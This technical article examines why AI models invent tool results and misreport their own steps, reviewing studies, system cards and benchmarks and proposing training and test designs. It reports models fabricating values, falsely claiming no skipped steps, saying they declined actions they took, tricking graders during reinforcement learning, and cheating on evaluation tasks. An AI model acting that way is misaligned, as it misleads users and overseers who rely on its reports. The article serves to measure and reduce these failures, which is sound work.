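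Halstead and Westover propose a different cause, which depends on what the grader can read. They studied claims about reasoning steps, not tool results. They asked o3-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, to follow a short program exactly to factor 6,340,427, then report whether it had skipped any steps. The number is 1,861 × 3,407, but the model almost always concluded that it was prime, and often reported that it had skipped nothing.

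Their explanation concerns deliberative alignment, OpenAI's method of training models to reason about written rules of conduct. In its reinforcement learning stage, a reward model scores the reply without seeing the reasoning. A false claim about how the model got its answer therefore doesn't lower the score if the reply looks right, but admitting a shortcut may. If so, false claims are rewarded most when the shortcut has probably given the right answer. A comment in the program implying that the number was prime did make such claims more common.

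Halstead and Westover also compared o1 with o1-preview, an earlier version that they say was trained without this reinforcement learning stage. They tried five versions of the prompt, about 30 times each.

| Prompt | False claims by o1-preview | False claims by o1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 9 |
| 2 | 9 | 30 |
| 3 | 12 | 26 |
| 4 | 15 | 30 |
| 5 | 22 | 28 |

That makes 61 false claims by o1-preview and 123 by o1. The rates in their text, 6.7% and 27%, don't match these counts. The increase from o1-preview to o1 fits their account, but the two models may also differ in other parts of their training. Halstead and Westover suggest another possible reason for the false claims. A request to check about 2,500 factors by hand may be so absurd that the model treats it as an invitation to pretend.

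The question about the method was in the same message as the problem, so the model's reasoning was still in its context when it answered. Discarded reasoning can't explain these false claims, although it may explain some of o3's.

There were similar arguments about web links that o1 gave when it couldn't browse. One suggestion was that training had rewarded answers that looked plausible. Another compared the model to an employee who must hand in a document with working links but has no internet access and no safe way to object. But models remember many real addresses from training, so a broken link alone doesn't show that the model recognised it as false.

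The accounts make different predictions. If false claims become rarer when the software keeps earlier reasoning in the context, the missing context was part of the cause. If they become rarer when training uses a grader that can read the reasoning and the tool log, the reward was part of it.

### OpenAI's training on broken tools

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) also attributes such behaviour partly to fallible graders, which models can learn to trick during reinforcement learning because successful attempts earn a high reward. OpenAI therefore gave gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning model in GPT-5, tasks that were partly or entirely impossible and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete them.

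Some tasks involved coding with an obstacle the model couldn't remove, such as missing network access. In others, OpenAI disabled the tools or made them return error codes, because earlier models had invented information when a browsing tool was unreliable. A third group left out something the model needed, such as the image a question referred to. The card compares the trained model with its predecessor, o3.

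| Test | o3 | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive replies on coding tasks | 47% | 17% |
| Deceptive replies with broken browsing tools | 61% | 11% |
| Deceptive replies about charts with the image removed | 87% | 9% |
| Unanswerable questions declined (AbstentionBench; higher is better) | 44% | 53% |

The broken-tools test measures something close to a fabricated tool result, and the drop from 61% to 11% is large. But the two models compared may differ in many other ways. To isolate the effect of this training, OpenAI would have needed to test a version of gpt-5-thinking trained without the impossible tasks, and the card reports no such test.

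The tests also closely resemble the training. The model improved most on broken tools and missing images, which OpenAI had simulated in training. On AbstentionBench, a public benchmark, the gain was much smaller, and gpt-5-thinking still failed to decline nearly half of the questions it should have declined. None of the four measures shows how often the model gave up on a task it could have completed.

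OpenAI also ran a monitor over the reasoning behind replies in ordinary conversations. It flagged about 4.8% of o3's replies as deceptive and 2.1% of gpt-5-thinking's. On a labelled test set, 81% of the monitor's flags were correct, and it caught 84% of the deceptive conversations. The share of correct flags would be lower in real traffic if deception is rarer there, as in the earlier audit of 1,000 transcripts. The percentages of flagged replies also include many kinds of deception unrelated to tools, such as leaving out requested citations.

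Later system cards also estimate deception on ordinary conversations. For the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), OpenAI took users' conversations with the previous model, removed identifying details, had the new model rewrite the last reply, and labelled the results automatically. It concluded that a very significant increase in deceptive behaviour was unlikely. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that some kinds of misbehaviour were more common than in GPT-5.4 Thinking and others less common.

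The estimated rate of fabricated facts rose. OpenAI suspects that removing identifying details caused some false positives. For example, a grader could wrongly flag a reply as fabricated if a name that supported it had been removed from the conversation. In a separate test on internal coding work, GPT-5.5 more often acted as though work already in the project was its own.

Estimates from ordinary conversations aren't comparable with the 11% for broken tools, because most users' tools work. They also don't describe OpenAI's newest systems, since OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists cards for GPT-6 models.

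### Setting up the training run

A developer who wants a model to admit tool failures has to include tool failures in training. The failures should vary, with timeouts, error codes, empty replies, missing fields and shortened lists. Each request used with a failing tool should also appear with a working one, as with the paired examples in fine-tuning.

Broken tools can make the problem worse if the score still depends only on the final answer. Suppose the tool is broken in 20% of attempts, the model reports every working lookup correctly for one point, and its guesses are right 30% of the time. The log-based rule in the table gives −1 for an unsupported quantity and +0.5 for admitting a real failure.

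| What the model does | Scored by final answer | Scored against the log |
|---|---|---|
| Reports results, guesses when the tool fails | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| Reports results, admits when the tool fails | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Always says that the lookup failed | 0 | 0.10 |

When only the final answer is scored, the broken tools just give the model practice at guessing. An honest model scores highest under the log-based rule, and one that always claims a failure gains little. The rule requires the harness to store each result exactly as the model received it, and to record whether the call was valid and whether the developer caused the failure.

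Another safeguard is to train on the exact tokens the model sampled. Some training code saves an attempt as text and tokenizes it later, which can split the same characters into different tokens. The model might have written "417" as one token, while retokenizing the text produces "4" and "17". The trainer then adjusts the probabilities of tokens the model never sampled.

Rendering the finished conversation again can do more damage by removing evidence the model had when it wrote its answer. The chat template may strip earlier reasoning, or a length limit may remove old tool results, and the trainer then scores the answer without them.

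To prevent this, the harness should save the token IDs of each model turn with the context that produced them. The trainer should build its loss from those IDs, with tool results masked as usual. Before the first update, the developer can have the trainer recompute the log-probability of every sampled token and compare it with the value recorded when the model wrote it. The two should agree apart from small numerical differences. If the "37" in an answer had a log-probability of −0.05 when the model wrote it and has −3.20 in the trainer, the tool result is probably missing from the trainer's context.

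## Testing a trained model for invented results

To see how the finished model behaves when a lookup fails, a developer has to make lookups fail and read the model's replies to the user. Checks on the data and the trainer don't show this.

### Questions, failures and labels

The test questions should ask for values that the model can't remember or work out. For example, a question could ask how many units of K-417 are in stock, where K-417 is an invented code that never appeared in training. A question about a capital city is unsuitable because the model could answer correctly from memory after a failed search.

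Sethi and colleagues built such a test from 16 fictional systems, including banking, stock control and medical records, each with one tool. For each system, they wrote eight questions for each of eight kinds of failure, making 1,024 questions in total. Their harness forces a tool call on the first turn, allows further calls on the next two turns and then prohibits them. Every call returns the same unusable reply, so retrying can't help. Because the harness forces the first call, the test measures only what the model does with a failed result.

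A second model then gives each reply one of four labels. The examples below suppose that `get_stock` reported success but returned a garbled quantity.

| Label | Example reply |
|---|---|
| Honest report | "The stock system returned an unreadable value, so I can't confirm the quantity." |
| False excuse | "I don't have permission to view stock levels." |
| Hedged value | "There seem to be 37 units, but the record may be corrupted." |
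| Fabrication | "There are 37 units." |

Sethi and colleagues call the first two an honest report and an unfaithful refusal. Their main measure is the dishonest rate, the share of replies that are fabrications or false excuses. The hedged label applied to only one reply in 5,111.

The labeller has to know what the tool can do to recognise a false excuse. In 336 of the 1,024 items, the question fell outside the tool's stated purpose, so that was a true reason to decline. A human annotator checked ten replies to these items that the labelling model had marked as false excuses, and rejected all ten labels. Sethi and colleagues therefore based their main results on the other 688 items. On those, the labelling model agreed with the annotator 94.4% of the time, but the whole validation sample had only 30 replies.

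The fabrication label covers both invented values and replies that repeat the unusable text, such as "The quantity is [REDACTED]". A tester who suspects the training data should count the two separately. Training a model on answers without the tool results behind them can be expected to make it invent more values, but there is no reason to expect it to repeat more placeholders. Repeated placeholders are also less likely to mislead anyone.

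### Signalled and unsignalled failures

Sethi and colleagues ran the full test on Gemini 2.5 Flash. When the prompt told the model to base its answer on the value the tool returned, 97 of 688 replies (14.10%) were dishonest, and all but one of those were fabrications. Without that instruction, the dishonesty rate was 10.17%. The kind of failure affected the rate much more than the prompt did, as the table shows. Each rate in the table comes from 86 trials.

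| What the tool returned | Status in the reply | Dishonest, neutral prompt | Dishonest, deployment prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A redaction marker in place of the value | ok | 30.2% | 45.3% |
| Garbled characters in place of the value | ok | 16.3% | 23.3% |
| An outdated or unavailable value | ok | 7.0% | 18.6% |
| Data without the expected field | ok | 11.6% | 14.0% |
| No data | ok | 5.8% | 8.1% |
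| A reply cut off before the value | ok | 8.1% | 3.5% |
| A server error | error | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| A timeout | error | 1.2% | 0.0% |

Under the deployment prompt, the model never hid an error that the tool reported, though 172 trials are too few to rule out a true rate of one or two per cent. It often failed to detect the problem when the tool reported success but returned no usable value. A test that uses only timeouts and server errors could therefore pass a model that invents values in other conditions.

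The "no data" row, at 8.1%, is the closest to a transcript with a deleted result. This benchmark has no condition in which the model's next turn directly follows the call with no tool message, so a developer worried about deleted results should add one.

These rates are weak evidence about what causes fabrication, because Sethi and colleagues trained none of the models they tested. They also tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and two open OpenAI models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, under three of the prompts. In these three models, the deployment prompt raised fabrication by 6 to 17 percentage points compared with the neutral one. A few words in a prompt can therefore change the rate as much as a developer might hope to change it by repairing the data, so a developer comparing two versions of a model has to use exactly the same prompt for both.

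### The status flag

Sethi and colleagues then tried three changes to the deployment prompt.

| Prompt | Dishonest replies |
|---|---|
| Deployment prompt, unchanged | 14.10% |
| With an added instruction to verify the result | 6.54% |
| With the instruction to rely on the tool replaced by one to verify the result | 4.51% |
| With an added instruction to write a status line first | 0.87% |

The last version requires the model to begin with a line reading either `retrieval_status: OK` or `retrieval_status: FAILED`. Of the 688 items, 92 improved and one got worse. Sethi and colleagues attribute the improvement to the prompt naming a state the model can report instead of an answer. That is plausible, but some of the improvement may come from the instruction's list of what counts as a failure. The list includes empty results, redacted placeholders and unreadable text, and it covers most of the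 failures in the benchmark.

The same instruction helped less in the prompts of three agent frameworks (software packages for building agents). The dishonest rate on held-out systems fell from 28.29% to 6.09% with CrewAI's prompt, from 13.41% to 3.56% with LlamaIndex's, and from 12.06% to 5.81% with smolagents'.

Software can also read the line. When the model wrote FAILED, its reply was honest more than 99% of the time. When it left the line out, it fabricated a value nearly half the time, so a missing line is also a warning. Sethi and colleagues suggest training models to write the line. This is a suitable target because the context always contains what the model needs to choose between OK and FAILED. A developer who rewrites answers for missing results could begin each one with FAILED, provided that answers based on working lookups begin with OK.

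However, tests that measure the effect of training data should leave the flag out of the prompt at first. If the flag brings every version of the model down to about 1%, the differences between versions become too small to see.

Every lookup in the benchmark failed, so a model that always wrote FAILED would have had a perfect score. The results don't show whether the flag makes a model reject good data.

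### Pairing each failure with a working lookup

A benchmark avoids that problem if it pairs every failing task with a working one. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has 263 such pairs in 42 simulated environments. The two tasks in a pair differ in one detail, so that the agent should act in one and decline or ask a question in the other. A model passes a pair only if it gets both tasks right, so a model that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that chooses at random averages at most 25%.

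One of the eight categories, with 30 to 39 pairs, covers tool failure. GPT-5.5 did best there, passing 76.1% of pairs, and DeepSeek V3.2 did worst with 25.1%. A model can fail a pair either because it can't do the working task or because it doesn't hold back in the failing one. GPT-5 passed 62.3% of pairs and lost its points on working tasks that it couldn't do. It held back in every failing task whose working twin it had completed. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had the best average over all eight categories, held back in only 60.3% of such tasks. A developer should report the two halves separately, as with over-refusal after repairing a dataset.

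Success on the working tasks didn't predict restraint on the failing ones. Within each model, the correlation between the two was slightly negative on average. In some categories, the agent could discover the problem only by using tools. In 74% of the failures in those categories, it had already seen the problem in a tool result and continued anyway, so missing information can't explain those cases.

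Sethi and colleagues point out that this benchmark measures whether an agent refrains from acting, not whether it reports the failure truthfully. It does count one kind of false report, in which the agent carries out the action and then tells the user that it declined. This happened in 115 runs, or 2.6% of those where the agent should have held back. In tasks that involved changing something, GPT-5.1 did this about one time in ten. The false statement is about the agent's own action, so it isn't an invented tool result, but a tester can catch both by comparing the reply with the log.

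### Separating harness faults from training faults

Gurram's harness could accept a final answer before a tool call had run. Across the 13 models, the share of runs with an invented result ranged from 0% to 42.5%. The table shows some of these models. The overall rates come from a fixed rule, and a language model judged the replies in runs without a call.

| Model | Runs with a tool call | Invented results, all runs | Invented results, runs without a call |
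|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B | 37% | 42.5% | 97 of 126 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5% | 38.5% | 131 of 190 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40% | 14.5% | 29 of 120 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 85% | 11.0% | 28 of 30 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 86% | 10.5% | 24 of 28 |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 0.0% | no such runs |

When no call ran, GPT-4.1-mini invented a result in 28 of 30 cases (93%), compared with 131 of 190 (69%) for Gemini 2.0 Flash. GPT-4.1-mini's overall rate was still much lower than Gemini's because it usually waited for the tool. GPT-4o invented no results, but it always made a call, so its rate doesn't show what it would write without a result.

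This matters when a developer compares a model before and after training. If fine-tuning taught the model to stop after each call, its overall rate of invented results would fall in this harness, even if it still guessed whenever a lookup failed. The developer should therefore separately count invented results in runs where no call ran and those that followed a call and a failed reply. The second rate is the one that results deleted from the training data should affect, while the first depends heavily on the harness.

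The developer can check the harness directly by saving the exact tokens the model received after a failed lookup and having the model continue from them in a separate script. If the invented value disappears, the harness probably let the model write too early or failed to pass on the tool's message. If it remains, the cause is in the model or the prompt. The developer can then run the original model on the same tokens to see whether their own fine-tuning made the problem worse.

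The scoring method can also hide the fault. One common method compares the answer with a stored reference text. A word-matching rule of this type marked Gemini 2.0 Flash right in 63.4% of 306 tasks. Gurram's program, which checked the calls and values against what the tools should have returned, marked it right in 5.6%. People made the same mistake when they had only the reference text. Three annotators disagreed with the program on 18 of the 85 runs that both had scored. In eight of those 18, the agent had run no tool and had described a plausible result, which the annotators accepted. Like an automatic claim checker, a human labeller needs to see the tool's actual output.

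Simulated tools seem acceptable for this kind of test. Gurram gave four OpenAI models the same 80 tasks with simulated and with real tools, and counted confident answers given without a successful tool call. The rate was 13.8% with simulated tools and 11.6% with real ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. For GPT-4.1, however, the rate was 8.8 percentage points lower with real tools.

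### Reports about released models

Published tests of commercial models show that models also invent results when they have received the real ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a pattern in which the model misreported tool output that was wrong or surprising. In one scenario, a tool returned 492 for a mathematics problem whose correct answer was 491, and the model told the user that the tool had returned 491.

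Anthropic traced which internal features had contributed to the answer. The tool result pushed the model towards 492, but the model had already computed 491 while reading the question, and this earlier computation had more influence on the answer. Anthropic concluded that the model had not set out to deceive. After it wrote 491, however, features associated with deception became active. When Anthropic had the model continue the conversation as the user, it produced replies such as "hold on, are you sure the output is 491?" Anthropic takes this as evidence that the model recognised afterwards that its report was false.

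This is a fabricated tool result in the strict sense, but the real result was in the context, so the missing-result mechanism doesn't explain it. The account includes no overall rate for the behaviour and no analysis of whether any training data encouraged it. It is still a reason to test with working lookups that return odd values. If `get_stock` returns −3 units, the model should report −3 and perhaps question it, but not change it to 3.

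METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's separate assessment of sabotage risk from the same model. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) lists examples of clearly misaligned behaviour, but no misreported tool results. In the nearest examples, the model cheated on METR's own tasks, in 19 runs compared with 5 for the previous model, and excused unfinished work in its reasoning as "directionally correct". METR warns that its setup and its checks for cheating differed between the two models.

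In its review, METR argues that models can recognise artificial test scenarios, so good behaviour in them is weaker evidence of how a model will behave in real use. A long series of lookups that all fail would be easy to recognise. A tester can make the test more realistic by placing a few failures among many working lookups. METR also recommends keeping some assessment methods out of the model's development. For example, the developer could leave two or three kinds of tool failure out of the training data and use them only for testing. OpenAI's tests with broken browsing tools resembled its training tasks, so they couldn't provide this check.

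Later system cards don't settle whether the behaviour changed. The summary in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports markedly better honesty when the model works as an agent. For example, it fails to report flawed code far less often. The summary in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports slightly more factual hallucination than in Opus 4.8, and a surprising number of confident answers when the model was unsure. Neither finding measures how often the model misreports tool results.

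*Why does Claude Code's Opus 4.8 fabricate tool results?* (2026), a page by an independent user, collects complaints that Opus 4.8 invents tool results in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. According to these reports, when one of several parallel calls fails, the software cancels the others, and their results come back empty or with a cancellation notice. The model then sometimes writes the output it expected. Some users say the problem disappears when they switch back to Opus 4.7.

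These reports are unverified and give no rates or controlled comparison, and the page advertises a paid handbook on the subject. But the sequence is plausible and easy to test. A tester can have the model request the stock of K-417, K-418 and K-419 together, cancel the second call, and count how often the model gives a quantity for K-418. The test should cover both an empty reply and an explicit cancellation notice, since Sethi and colleagues' results suggest that the notice would help. Repeating the test with another model, then with another harness, would show whether the problem comes from the model or the harness.

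### An experiment to isolate the cause

None of these tests can show that incomplete transcripts cause invented results, because they compare finished models that differ in many ways. To test that, an experimenter would have to train several copies of one model on data that differs only in the suspected fault. Four training sets are enough to distinguish between the main explanations.

| Training set | What the model reads before the answer | What it learns to write |
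|---|---|---|
| Complete, results masked | The call and the result, 37 | The call and "37 units" |
| Complete, results trained on | The call and the result, 37 | The call, the result and "37 units" |
| Results deleted, answers kept | The call and an empty tool message | The call and "37 units" |
| Results deleted, answers rewritten | The call and an empty tool message | The call and "The lookup returned nothing" |

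In the two sets with deletions, the experimenter should delete the same randomly chosen half of the results and leave the rest complete and masked. If every result were deleted, the models would get no practice in reading results, which could itself explain a poor score. These two sets must also have identical contexts. If one had an empty tool message and the other an error message, the experimenter couldn't tell whether the rewritten answers or the error messages had caused a difference in scores.

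Comparing the complete masked set with the set that has deleted results and kept answers tests the central claim. If the loss argument is right, the model trained on the second set should invent more values after a failed lookup. If both models invent values equally often, the habit probably came from earlier training, which is consistent with Kalai and colleagues' account. The two complete sets show whether training on results does any harm. Comparing kept with rewritten answers shows how much the answer matters when the result has been deleted. If the model trained on rewritten answers invents fewer values than the one trained on complete transcripts, clean data alone is not enough, which is what Li and colleagues found with retrieved documents.

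The four copies should start from the same model and train for the same number of steps. When the loss includes tool results, the experimenter should divide it by the number of the model's own tokens, so that the calls and answers keep their usual weight. Every copy should train on the token that ends its turn. The experimenter should test the starting model, and each copy several times during training, to see whether guessing appears as early as expected from the loss argument.

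Each test should include every kind of failed lookup, including an empty tool message and no tool message at all. It should also include working lookups that return random quantities, so that a correct quantity shows that the model read the result. The copy trained on results should also go through a second round with the software's stop turned off.

### How many test items the experiment needs

Suppose that one copy invents a value in 14% of failed lookups, and the experimenter wants to detect a fall to 7% in another. The usual aim is 80% power, which means that the experiment would find a real difference of this size statistically significant four times out of five. With a two-sided test at the 5% level, the number of independent items for each copy is approximately

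$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2} = 7.85 \times \frac{0.1204 + 0.0651}{0.0049} \approx 297$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level, and 0.84 comes from the 80% power. The required sample size changes greatly with the difference between the rates.

| Fall to detect | Independent items per copy |
|---|---|
| 45% to 22% | about 60 |
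| 14% to 3% | about 100 |
| 14% to 7% | about 300 |
| 14% to 10% | about 1,030 |
| 0.87% to 0.43% | about 5,200 |

The first row shows the advantage of concentrating on failures that often lead the model to invent a result, such as redacted values. The last row shows why the status flag should stay out of the prompt. Detecting the fall from 14% to 7% takes about 400 items per copy if the experimenter plans three comparisons and divides the 5% significance level among them to limit false alarms.

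All these numbers hold only if the items are independent, and questions about the same tool are not. In Sethi and colleagues' test, the 95% interval around 14.10% runs from 8.05% to 20.75%, because the rate differed so much between the 16 systems. If the 688 items had been independent, it would run from about 11.5% to 16.7%. Judging by the widths, the 688 items carried roughly as much information as 115 independent ones. At that ratio, it would take about 1,800 items of this kind to match the precision of 300 independent items.

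Adding systems would help more than adding questions about the same systems. Giving every copy the same questions also helps, because the experimenter can compare replies question by question, which largely cancels out the differences between systems.

Adding test items doesn't correct for random variation between training runs. Two copies of a model trained on the same data in a different random order will behave somewhat differently. Suppose this alone makes the rate of invented results vary between runs with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. With one run per training set, about one in ten comparisons between identical sets would show a difference of 7 points or more. Averaging five runs per set would reduce that to fewer than one in a thousand.

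Five runs on each of four sets makes 20 fine-tuning runs. An experimenter who can't do that many should cut training sets before cutting repeated runs. They should keep the complete masked set and the set with results deleted but answers kept, because comparing these two tests whether the missing results cause the guessing.
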